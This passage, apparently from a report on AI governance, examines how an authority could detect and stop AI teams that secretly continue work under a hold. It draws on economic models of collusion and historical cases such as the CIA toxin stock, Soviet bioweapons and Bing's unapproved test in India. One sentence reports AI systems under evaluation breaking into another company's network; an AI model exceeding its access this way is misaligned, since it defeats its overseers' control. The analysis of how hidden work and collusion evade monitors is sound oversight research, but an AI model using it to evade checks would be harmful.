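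Even if a hidden project affected A's reported scores, the authority would need time to be sure. Suppose the scores normally rise by one point a month, the project doubles that rate, and any single score has a standard error of two points. After three months, A's score is three points above its old trend, which could still be due to chance. The gap takes four months to reach twice the standard error, and a three-month project would be over by then.

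The authority would do better to look for records that conflict. Suppose it starts with a 5% suspicion that A is hiding something, then finds that a site draws more power than A's declared processors need, that a rerun test finishes much sooner than A's log implies, and that several specialists have changed projects without a clear reason. If each finding is three times as likely when a team is hiding something, and the findings are independent, the suspicion rises to 59%. If all three came from the same innocent event, such as a hurried move to new machines, they count as one finding and the suspicion rises only to 14%. So the authority should collect records from parties who don't work together, such as the electricity company, the processor supplier and A's own staff, because A would then have to give an explanation that fits all of them.

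## Does rivalry between teams help the overseer learn the truth?

An authority with more than one team can learn about team A from team B. B's researchers work on similar problems, understand A's claims, and may be glad to see A caught in a false one. The authority can compare the two teams' results or ask one team about the other.

### Yardstick competition

A regulated monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator sets its price to cover whatever the firm spends. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, similarly pays hospitals by diagnosis.

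For example, suppose three hospitals spend $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000 per patient to treat the same condition. The third receives the average of the other two hospitals' costs, $9,500, and loses $1,500 on each patient. If it cuts its cost by $1,000, its price stays the same and it keeps the whole saving. This also weakens the ratchet effect, since a hospital's own success doesn't raise its target.

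The same comparison can help explain a research team's poor result. Suppose the authority asks A and B each to cut the cost of training a model by 40%, and A manages only 10% while B manages 30%. The simplest reading is that 10 points of A's 30-point shortfall come from the difficulty of the problem, and the other 20 come from A making less effort, having worse luck or holding back a result.

A team's failure to deliver is also more informative when a rival succeeds. In the earlier example, a diligent team completed the project only one time in five, so a missing result raised the authority's suspicion only from 10% to 12%. Suppose success is that rare because the problem has a one in four chance of being solvable this year, and a diligent, honest team solves a solvable problem four times in five. If B delivers and A doesn't, the authority's suspicion of A rises to 36%. If neither delivers,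 it rises only to 11%.

This works only if the two teams face the same difficulty. Shleifer's scheme can adjust for differences the regulator can observe, such as one hospital having older patients, but nobody can observe how hard a new research method is until someone gets it to work. If A and B are trying unrelated methods, the authority learns nothing about A from B's success, and the suspicion stays at 12%. An authority that divides the field between its teams to avoid duplication therefore gives up most of what it could learn by comparing them.

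With only two teams, the overseer also has little to compare. B's 30% may have been luck, but if nine other teams had all managed about 30%, A would clearly stand out.

Agreement between teams can also mislead the overseer if both teams miss the same things. Suppose a safety test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If teams A and B test the same model with independent methods, both miss the ability only 9% of the time. If they use the same method and it fails for the same reason, both miss it 30% of the time, so the second all-clear adds no evidence that the model is safe.

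### Asking a second expert

In cheap talk, a single biased team conveys only part of what it knows. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, the decision maker knows their biases, and the second expert hears the first one's advice. Consulting both is never better than consulting the right one alone if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, the decision maker may learn the whole truth if the experts can also rebut each other.

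A like-minded second expert adds little. Suppose two teams, A and B, each want to go 0.1 faster than the safe pace, and the authority collects sealed reports and adopts the slower one. If the safe pace is 0.5 and A reports 0.5, B neither gains nor loses by reporting 0.6. If A reports 0.6 too, both get the pace they want, so both will probably report 0.6. If the authority subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, they would again just add more.

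An expert with an opposing bias can do much better. Suppose C, a safety group that knows as much as B, wants to go 0.1 slower than the safe pace. C reports a pace first, and B may then object. The authority accepts the objection only if B asks for a pace at least 0.2 higher.

Suppose the safe pace is 0.5, B wants 0.6 and C wants 0.4. If C truthfully reports 0.5, B could get only 0.7 or more by objecting. B likes that no better than 0.5, so it stays quiet. If C reports 0.4 instead, B can object and get the 0.6 it wants. C does better by telling the truth, because 0.5 is closer to 0.4 than 0.6 is.

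The method works up to a safe pace of 0.8, because above that the scale has no room to ask for 0.2 more. If B reported first and C objected, it would instead fail below 0.2, where the work is most dangerous. So in this example, the authority should hear from the cautious expert first.

Two AI teams, A and B, may share an interest on one question and have opposing interests on another. Both would probably like the authority to let the whole field go faster, so B's agreement with A about that is weak evidence. If the authority asks whether A has broken its hold, B has a reason to expose A, because a stricter hold on A would improve B's position.

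Team B may still keep quiet about team A to protect itself. Suppose B would gain 5 from a crackdown on A, but there is a one in five chance that inspectors would then examine the same method at B, in which case B would lose 40. Reporting A carries an expected loss of 8, which outweighs the gain of 5, so B says nothing. The authority would hear more if it promised not to use B's report as grounds for restricting B, though keeping that promise would mean giving up some useful inspections.

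### When rivals cooperate

A and B could also cooperate against the authority. If each reports a saving of only 10%, the authority may conclude that the problem is hard and give both teams easy targets. The teams don't need an explicit agreement to do this, because each can see that the other's modest results help it.

Suppose easy targets are worth 10 a year to each team. B could report its true result, win processors worth 25, and lose the easy targets from then on. At an annual discount rate of 10%, keeping quiet forever is worth 110, so the authority would have to offer B more than 85 on top of the processors. If B expects the arrangement to last only two more years, keeping quiet is worth about 19, and B reports its true result without any extra reward. Collusion is therefore most likely between two permanent teams with steady budgets, and much less likely if each thinks it is a year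 away from beating the other.

A team and its inspector may also collude against the authority. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this in 1986 in a model of a hierarchy with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor can hide evidence against the agent in return for a favour.

Suppose A would give up 100 to hide a violation, but the favours it can offer, such as a future job, are worth only 60 to the inspector. The authority then has to pay the inspector at least 60 for proof of a violation. If one visit in ten produces such proof, this costs the authority an average of 6 per visit. The authority should pay only for evidence it can verify, because otherwise the reward would encourage false accusations.

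*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds an earlier agreement, made before the supervisor inspects, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. A may be able to offer much less this way. Before a visit, the inspector expects to earn 6 from looking properly. If looking properly takes effort worth 4, the inspector's net gain is only 2, so a routine favour worth slightly more than 2 is enough to make the inspector careless.

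Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this type of collusion if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Inspecting an AI laboratory is expensive and not very likely to find anything. The authority would probably need to have a second inspector repeat some of the work, as Gujarat's regulator did, and would have to pay both inspectors.

### Soviet missile designers

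The Soviet Union developed its missiles and space rockets in competing design bureaus, whose work its leaders could not easily judge. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev and other party leaders went to see a new missile at Sergei Korolev's bureau. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) quotes Khrushchev recalling that they walked around it "like peasants at a bazaar". They soon had confidence in Korolev, who could now telephone Khrushchev directly.

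Korolev later quarrelled with Valentin Glushko, the leading rocket engine designer, over the propellants for the N-1, a huge rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the moon. They almost came to blows and eventually stopped speaking. Korolev went ahead without Glushko, and the programme collapsed after a series of explosions, as Glushko had warned.

Rivalry had produced a warning that turned out to be right about the outcome, but the leadership had trouble telling it apart from a competitor's complaint. The explosions don't prove that Glushko was right about the propellants, since shortages and poor management also damaged the N-1.

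Designers also competed for the leader's favour. Vladimir Chelomei, who ran another bureau, hired Khrushchev's son Sergei. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*, Chelomei's and Korolev's bureaus both appealed to Khrushchev, who in early 1964 chose Chelomei's for a flight around the moon. That didn't settle the matter, as NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet programme, recounts that officials later told the two designers to work out how to unify their spacecraft and a minister set up "yet another" commission to examine both bureaus' work.

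Khrushchev learned more when he could watch the rockets fly. In September 1964 he saw launches of Chelomei's UR-200 and its competitor, the R-36, from Mikhail Yangel's bureau. The first two UR-200s had failed, though later ones had flown. Soon afterwards he ended the UR-200 project in favour of the R-36, even though his son Sergei worked for Chelomei. The flights may not have been the deciding factor. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on Soviet rocketry, Sergei was still wondering about his father's reasons in memoirs published in 2000.

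Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, had to judge another contest between Yangel and Chelomei, this time for a new generation of missiles. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M missile*, Chelomei proposed fairly simple and cheap upgrades of his existing UR-100. But the Federation of American Scientists' *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO* reports that the UR-100N he went on to build weighed more than twice as much at launch as the original. The argument became known as the "dispute of the century", and the armed forces ended it by adopting both designers' missiles, according to Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile*. Designers who expect the state to buy from both of them risk little by exaggerating.

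Lobbying may have mattered less than the memoirs suggest. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* argues that a handful of party leaders controlled the manned space programme throughout the 1960s, and that chief designers lost influence over it after 1960. But the leaders still depended on the designers to tell them what each rocket could do. They seem to have learned most from competition after both designs had flown, and to have received mostly promises and appeals before then.

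### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States set up its Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a second laboratory would also reduce the risk that all the country's designers shared the same blind spots. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and nuclear tests showed whether a design worked. Los Alamos also exposed the faults in Livermore's X-ray laser.

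Los Alamos and Livermore can still be good sources on each other. A person quoted by Washington Monthly would go to Livermore to hear what was wrong with a test facility at Los Alamos.

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories now rely heavily on computer simulations to judge whether ageing weapons still work. The laboratories use different codes and physical assumptions, so they have more confidence in results that agree and look for the reason when results differ. For years they modelled plutonium's behaviour differently, and they resolved some of their disagreements by checking closely how well each approach fitted the data.

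In 1996 and 1997 two separate teams re-examined the design and test history of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The laboratories considered less formal reviews easier to manage and didn't continue the practice. Under a process that began in 2008, each laboratory's director picks questions about his own weapons, and a team at the other laboratory answers them with its own models. The team reports directly to the director who asked, and he uses the findings in his annual letter on the state of the weapons.

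The National Academies report that laboratory directors say this process succeeds because it has "no winner and no loser". No funding depends on the result, so the two teams can speak freely. The process works well for finding honest mistakes, but it would probably be much less useful against a laboratory with something to hide, because the director chooses the questions and sees the answers first.

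The competition to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, was less friendly. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of officials from the Defense Department and from the agency that runs the laboratories. The reviews substantially improved both designs, but they also left deep resentment and a mistrust of the agency that persisted in 2015. Congress cancelled the warhead before anyone built a prototype.

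The National Academies mention concerns that the laboratories are becoming too alike, as staff move between them and officials encourage them to share codes. They recommend that the two continue to use different methods. Someone with a different approach can catch errors that in-house reviews miss. At Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts, a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety system that the staff had missed in their own reviews. Much of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves, so it is a better guide to the errors that reviewers caught than to those they missed.

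### A vote on a hydrogen bomb

On 11 May 1998 India tested what it said was a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion stage. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) had designed it, and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) was responsible for the instruments in the field. BARC put the explosion at about 45 kilotons, while DRDO's readings suggested much less.

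*Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam and Parthasarathi, 2009) describes how the government chose between the two sides. Santhanam, who worked for DRDO and had led the test project, says that in late 1998 the national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, invited both organisations and the heads of the armed forces to discuss a DRDO report on the readings. Neither side changed its mind after a long argument, so Mishra took a voice vote. He then announced that the government would stand by R. Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Santhanam thought the military chiefs were in no position to judge a yield.

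He took the dispute public in August 2009, saying the device had produced far less energy than the government claimed. In September he added that the fusion stage had failed. He pointed out that the explosion had left the shaft and the frame above it intact and had made no proper crater. A nearby 25-kiloton fission bomb had made a crater 25 metres across, so he argued that a 50-kiloton device should have made one almost 70 metres across.

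Chidambaram and Anil Kakodkar, the commission's chairman in 2009, replied at a press presentation. According to The Hindu, they put the fission bomb's yield at 15 kilotons and said that specialists from both organisations had discussed the DRDO data and found anomalies, so the data had to be rejected. The two devices had also been detonated in different kinds of rock. Samples from the thermonuclear site contained significant amounts of manganese-54 and sodium-22, which they regarded as evidence of fusion.

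Chidambaram also said he didn't understand Santhanam's crater calculation, which does look weak. A crater's width grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the yield in the same conditions would widen a 25-metre crater to only about 31 metres.

But foreign evidence supports Santhanam's broader claim. In Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis cites seismic analysis that put the combined yield of that day's explosions at only 12 kilotons. He thinks the device probably failed, and says American intelligence analysts reportedly reached the same conclusion.

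Both Indian sides had interests at stake. BARC was defending its own device, and Santhanam wanted India to stay out of a treaty banning nuclear tests. But Varadarajan (2009) recalls in *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted* that Santhanam said in 2007 that India should have no problem making its promise not to test legally binding, unless international security conditions changed. According to South Asian Voices (2025), scientists and independent analysts still disagree about the yield, and some Indian commentators use the doubts to argue for new tests.

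Mishra had two expert organisations with different interests, each with its own instruments at the site. But in Krishna and Morgan's model both experts know the truth, whereas BARC and DRDO may each have believed their own readings. A vote couldn't show which readings were right. Mishra might have learned more by giving both sets of readings to seismologists who worked for neither organisation.

### How much should the winner get?

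Competition between teams helps an overseer compare them, but it can also speed them up. In *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a researcher who wrote her doctoral thesis on competition in weapons design says the rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos was essential to the development of intercontinental missiles, which needed lighter and more powerful warheads. The American government wanted those warheads, but an AI authority trying to control the pace of its teams' work might find that rivalry makes them harder to restrain.

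Competing teams also have a reason to withhold results from each other, including safety methods that a rival could use. Withholding isn't inevitable, since the American weapons laboratories shared what they learned from failed tests. The authority could require A and B to do the same, and let each report its other results only to the authority.

The authority can also change how much the winner gets. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning extra processors, and a month of additional safety testing would cut a team's chance from 50% to 35%. The testing would also prevent later problems worth an average of 5 to the team. If the processors are worth 100, testing reduces the team's expected winnings by 15, so it skips the testing. If they are worth 30, the reduction is only 4.5, which is less than the 5 it gains, so it tests.

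B's willingness to report A depends on the same prize. If a proven violation disqualifies A, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, so B gains half the value of the processors. Suppose again that B loses 8 by reporting, because inspectors may then examine B too. With a prize of 30, B gains 15 from A's disqualification, which is more than it loses, so it reports. B doesn't report if the prize is below 16, and both teams skip the safety testing if it is above about 33.

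There may be no prize that leads teams both to do the testing and to report each other. If B loses 20 by reporting A, it needs a prize of more than 40 to report, and with a prize that large both teams would skip the testing. The authority also doesn't control the whole prize. Researchers who think the first team to automate AI research will lead the field for years have much more to gain from winning than next year's processors. The authority might therefore do better to reduce what teams lose by reporting than to make winning more valuable. If protection for teams that report a rival cut B's loss from 20 to 5, any prize above 10 would be enough for B to report A.

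## Have teams kept forbidden work going, and how were they found out?

The CIA kept a poison for five years after President Nixon had ordered the government to destroy it, and Russia's armed forces apparently carried on with germ weapons after President Yeltsin had banned them. If A continued its work under the hold, it would be doing much the same. Other teams have only worked without approval, which is a lesser offence. The US Navy now celebrates one of those teams.

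### Eleven grams of shellfish toxin

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. On 14 February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and ordered the destruction of all stocks beyond what defensive research needed. The CIA had a stock at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland that had secretly worked for the agency since 1952. A Senate committee under Frank Church later took evidence on what happened to the stock and published that evidence in *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

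Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, learned of both announcements from the newspapers. He drafted a memo on moving the CIA's stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore, but the senior official whose name was on it never signed it. Before the end of February, Fort Detrick offered Gordon the CIA's shellfish toxin, and he accepted it. He thought he was getting 5 grams, but investigators later found about 11, which a CIA official said was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if they swallowed it.

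William Colby, who headed the CIA by 1975, testified that the branch chief had kept the toxin because it was so difficult and expensive to isolate that destroying it made no sense. Gordon also told the senators that he and his two colleagues regarded the toxin as a chemical, because it didn't come from bacteria, and read Nixon's orders as covering weapons of war. He said nobody at the CIA had ever told him to search for such materials and destroy them.

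Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, remembered clear instructions to get rid of the stock. But the Church Committee's counsel recalled Helms saying that the president's directive was too secret to show to junior staff, including those who handled the poisons. Edward Schantz, a former Defense Department scientist, had seen essentially the same wording and told the committee that it plainly covered shellfish toxin. The senators found no written order inside the CIA, and the head of Gordon's division had destroyed some of its records.

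Very few people could have noticed that the toxin had been kept. The CIA cleared only two or three officers at a time for the Fort Detrick work, and no Defense Department inventory listed the 11 grams. When Gordon's chief told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, Gordon passed the message on, but the toxin had already left. The Army destroyed the rest, so Nixon's order seemed to have been carried out.

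Investigators found the toxin because Colby kept asking his staff to report any past activity that now looked questionable. In April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the CIA's link with Fort Detrick. Investigators looked for records, then searched the storerooms, and on 20 May they found the labelled bottles in a vault about 8 feet by 10. Colby told the White House and Congress, and kept the toxin as evidence.

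Anyone who had compared the contents of that vault with Nixon's order in 1970 could have found the toxin in an afternoon. The CIA's leaders relied on instructions being passed down the chain of command and never asked for a signed list in return. A's staff could also read their order as narrowly as Gordon read his. If the hold covers "models that do AI research", they may sincerely believe it doesn't cover a coding tool that plans experiments. The authority should send the exact wording to the people doing the work and ask them to list the doubtful cases.

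### Germ weapons after two bans

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme. Its scientists were breaking the treaty on orders from above. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the American and Soviet negotiators had dropped a ban on research and a right to inspect sites from the original British draft, so other countries had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

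Much of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Even senior scientists knew only part of the truth. The Guardian (2001) reported that Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, said he was long unaware that his work broke the treaty banning such weapons. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

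Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said, and the ministry backed down the next day. On 14 May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. A day later Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman takes this account as evidence that officials lied to Gorbachev.

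Leitenberg finds proof in Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. He adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too. A's leader could likewise hide a project from the authority while underestimating its size.

Boris Yeltsin, who took over in 1992, admitted that the programme had existed and banned it that April. He had reportedly told the British foreign secretary that the people running it were fanatics who wouldn't stop voluntarily, but he left them in their posts, and according to Leitenberg they advised him to continue the programme. In September 1992, after more defections, the United States and Britain declared that the programme was still running. The Spectator (1993) also reported signs that people were disobeying Yeltsin's order.

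A Russian spokesman later said in The Moscow Times' *Biological Weapons Denial* that the money had stopped with the order and that nobody would do the work without pay. Checking whether funding has stopped is a sensible way to tell whether a project has ended, but only for someone who can see the whole budget, and the officials who ran this programme had spent two decades hiding it inside civilian institutes.

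Outsiders could eventually check only the civilian part. American and European programmes paid to convert its laboratories, which gave visitors enough access to confirm that the staff had moved to legitimate work. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories, but negotiations dragged on and ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed in 2014, and Leitenberg says it remains unknown whether or when the programme stopped. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who had debriefed Pasechnik, told PBS that the greatest problem was "going to sleep" once a signed paper seemed to have dealt with the matter.

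Some American officials had also escaped supervision. The FBI and the Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author think the Soviets may have expanded their anthrax work because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. But Leitenberg doubts that the double agent's messages caused the decision to violate the treaty.

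### A last stage full of sand

In 1955 the US government chose a Navy rocket, Vanguard, to launch the first American satellite. Wernher von Braun's Army team in Huntsville, Alabama, had a proven missile and had wanted the job. The team went on testing nose cones with a rocket called Jupiter-C, which needed only a working fourth stage to reach orbit.

The government made sure that the first Jupiter-C, which flew on 20 September 1956, had sand ballast and no working motor in its fourth stage, so that the Army couldn't launch a satellite "accidentally". Spaceline's *Jupiter C Fact Sheet* records that the rocket climbed 682 miles and travelled 3,350 miles, far better than expected.

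The team obeyed the ban on launching but kept preparing. Its commander, Major General John Medaris, ended the tests in August 1957 after three flights and had the remaining rockets put in protective storage. According to David Darling's *Jupiter rocket*, Medaris wanted them available for a satellite attempt. Von Braun had also been in what the U.S. Army's *Jupiter-C launches Army's space mission* calls "silent coordination" with the laboratory director William Pickering and the physicist James Van Allen, who both later helped with the satellite.

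Nobody had to expose the forbidden work. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, von Braun offered to put up a satellite within 60 days of getting permission, and Medaris changed the figure to 90. The defence secretary gave the order on 8 November. Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the order.

The sand was an unusually good control because an inspector could check it before launch without trusting the team or understanding its intentions, and nobody could change it after liftoff. But it controlled only the launch. A team could similarly obey a hold on training a model while it collected the data, wrote the code and reserved the processors. It could then start training within days if the hold ended or the team decided to ignore it. The authority would have to decide beforehand whether to allow such preparations.

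### A missile the Navy hadn't asked for

The heat-seeking Sidewinder missile was never prohibited, but William McLean, a physicist at the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California, began developing it without an order. The Navy hadn't asked for the missile and the Air Force didn't want it, according to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder*. Washington preferred large radar-guided missiles that could hit a bomber from far away.

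The station let its staff tinker alongside their assigned work, so McLean's local superiors knew what he was doing. Air & Space Magazine's *Sidewinder* reports that the project had no official backing and came close to cancellation several times. It survived this way for years. In January 1954 a Sidewinder damaged a target aircraft, and in May 1956 the missile faced the Air Force's own radar-guided Falcon in a shoot-off in New Mexico. By then its builders wanted all the attention they could get. The project became official because it worked, and the Office of Naval Research now proudly introduces it as a side project in *Sidewinder missile*.

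Sidewinder's reputation for being cheap is less certain. Defense Media Network quotes people who worked on the rival Sparrow missile, which Washington did direct, complaining that Sidewinder really cost as much as Sparrow but nobody had counted all the money China Lake spent. They had an obvious reason to say so. But if they were right, an overseer reading the accounts would have seen the test station's spending without seeing that some of it went to a missile.

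### Ten times the growth

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a new review system.

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was studying bat coronaviruses at the time. It received nearly $8 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2014 and 2021, some of which helped fund research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to The Intercept (2023). In 2016 NIH accepted that EcoHealth's plans to combine parts of different bat viruses fell outside the pause, but required EcoHealth to stop the experiment and tell NIH immediately if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

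The HHS Office of Inspector General found in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) that EcoHealth hadn't notified NIH immediately and that NIH had given it little guidance on the condition. NIH could tell that the growth had passed the limit only from a late progress report, and it didn't ask for that report until nearly two years after the due date, as Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023) also notes. A result obtained just after one annual report could therefore have taken almost three years to reach NIH.

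EcoHealth disputed the central charge. It had said in 2021 that it reported the data as soon as it knew of them, in its annual report of April 2018, and that NIH reviewed them without asking for anything more. It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, saying it had been locked out. If the 2018 report contained the relevant result, EcoHealth didn't withhold it, and NIH failed to recognise its importance.

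The audit is weak evidence that EcoHealth kept forbidden work going, because NIH had ruled that the work was allowed. It is better evidence of what happens when a team has to report itself for crossing a threshold. EcoHealth also depended on Wuhan for the records and couldn't obtain them, so NIH was two steps away from the experiment. The dispute became public after journalists obtained grant documents and members of Congress asked questions. NIH had already cancelled the grant in 2020, and in January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

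### A chatbot in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. By later accounts it used GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such systems first. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, an Indian news report summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, says Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

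Some OpenAI staff knew about the test, but the company's directors didn't. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Madhyamam also says OpenAI's leadership didn't know at the time, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from less senior staff. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

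Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes public evidence that the chatbot was already behaving badly during the test, by late November. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the tests had used GPT-4, and confirmed it only after the *New Yorker* published its findings. By then, Microsoft had already launched the new Bing to the public, in February 2023.

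Any user in India could have told the safety board that the chatbot was being tested, but wouldn't have known which model it ran on or that the model needed approval. An authority might hear about an unapproved release from users very quickly and still take years to establish that the release broke a rule.

### When companies look the other way

Management researchers call unauthorised projects in companies bootlegging. The usual definition is research that employees organise secretly, without permission, but for the company's benefit. The best-known result is the Post-it note. In 1968 a researcher at the American company 3M discovered a glue that was too weak for its intended purpose, and the company abandoned the project. He kept working on it underground for six years, until a colleague helped him find a use for it, as Criscuolo and ter Wal (2017), in *Don't cramp my style!*, recount.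 (3M has long let its technical staff spend some of their time on ideas of their own, so this was a mild form of disobedience.)

There is some evidence that bootlegging makes people more inventive. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going underground*, found that researchers who did more of it also had better records of innovation. They argue that secrecy lets people explore unfamiliar territory and delay having half-formed ideas judged. They tried to rule out the possibility that good researchers simply get away with more bootlegging. But researchers who increased their bootlegging while the company was making its procedures more formal were less likely to innovate.

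Augsdörfer found little reason for managers to worry that secret projects will pull a company in all directions. In his research, bootleggers mostly made small improvements by trial and error and stayed close to what the company already did. But people also have motives that don't serve the company. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025), in *The nature of underground innovation*, distinguish employees on a mission to help the organisation from those who build something for their own use and those who are just exploring.

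It is still unclear how common bootlegging is. Masoudnia (2012) found only a handful of studies, most based on one or a few cases, because the people involved hide their work from both managers and researchers.

Companies can tolerate bootlegging because they usually lose little when a secret project fails. Suppose each project uses 1 unit of staff time and one in 20 leads to a product worth 50 units. The average project then gains the company 1.5 units. If each project also had a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that lost the company 5,000 units, the average would fall to a loss of 3.5, although 999 managers in 1,000 would still see nothing go wrong. B's secret work on a better office tool is like the first kind of project, and A's work in breach of its hold may be like the second. An authority could openly give both teams time for unapproved ideas, provided they log them and stay away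 from anything under a hold.

### How each case came out

| Case | What the rule was | Who knew | How long it lasted | How it came out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish toxin | Destroy the stock | A branch chief and a few colleagues | 5 years | A CIA officer answered a general request | A search of the storerooms |
| Soviet germ weapons | Treaty in force from 1975, Yeltsin's ban in 1992 | Senior officials, and many scientists in part | At least 17 years | Defectors | Conversion of the civilian sites; unknown at the military ones |
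| Jupiter-C | No satellite launch | The Army team | Over a year of preparation | The team offered its rocket | Permission to launch |
| Sidewinder | No approval, but no ban | The test station | Several years | The team showed that it worked | Official adoption |
| Bat coronaviruses | Stop and report if growth passes a limit | EcoHealth and Wuhan; NIH's knowledge is disputed | Up to about 3 years unreported, on the auditors' account | A late report, then journalists and Congress | Loss of funding |
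| Bing in India | Safety board approves first | Microsoft and some OpenAI staff | About 3 months | A private remark and users' posts | The public launch |

Routine checks exposed none of these projects. NIH had a reporting system but did not monitor it, and the 1970 inventories missed the toxin. Most of the projects came to light through individuals, often ones the overseer would not have thought to ask. Pasechnik had to leave the country, and legal protection for informants would not have helped him.

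The table also leaves out projects that nobody discovered. Suppose ten secret projects leave plenty of physical evidence and ten leave hardly any, and investigators uncover eight of the first group and one of the second. Eight of the nine known cases would then involve plenty of physical evidence, although half of all the secret projects left hardly any. A historian who studied only the known cases would conclude that hidden work nearly always leaves plenty of physical evidence.

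The successes are misleading for a similar reason. McLean wanted people to hear about Sidewinder, whereas an engineer whose secret missile never flew had good reason not to mention it. If 100 people start secret projects and only the five who succeed talk about them, bootlegging will seem to always work. Surveys such as the one by Criscuolo and colleagues reduce this problem because they cover the activity itself and not only its successes, but they still depend on people admitting to it.

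### Whether AI work leaves the same traces

A rocket launch is visible for miles, and China Lake had to test-fire its missile. The nearest equivalent for an AI team is a public release, after which strangers will use the model and discuss it online. A model that only A's staff use is never exposed in this way. It may cause an accident that outsiders notice, as the systems under evaluation at OpenAI did when they broke into another company's network. But a suspicious accident can remain unexplained for years, as the one at Sverdlovsk did.

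Training a large model needs a building full of processors, just as a germ weapons programme needs factories, so training is the easiest stage to detect. The finished model is much more like the shellfish toxin, because it takes up little space. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Running it for many people requires a lot of processors, but storing it doesn't, and an inspector who finds one copy can't tell whether there is another.

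Discovery can also take years. The toxin stayed hidden for 63 months. If hidden AI projects took five years to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery each month, only about one in ten would be found within six months. A single case can't establish the rate, and AI projects might be found sooner because AI laboratories attract far more journalists than a CIA storeroom did. But even the quickest discovery in the table came too late to affect the work, because the chatbot in India had served its purpose by the time anyone in authority investigated.

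Colby's question took the least effort of the methods that worked. An authority that interviews A's staff should also ask it of people in neighbouring projects, then search the storage as well as the records, as Colby's investigators did.

The hold should also include a rule for models that A has already trained. The branch chief kept the toxin because it had been expensive to make and would be hard to replace. A's researchers would feel the same about a model that took months to train, and they could keep it for no more than the price of a drive.

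## Once it knows, can the authority slow the team?

Suppose an inspector finds the drive, and the authority learns that A continued after the hold to build models that do AI research. The authority can cut A's processors, refuse permission for the next stage of the work, move or dismiss A's staff, or reduce A's budget. It needs to know more about A to use most of these measures, and some take effect much faster than others.

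### Cutting the processors

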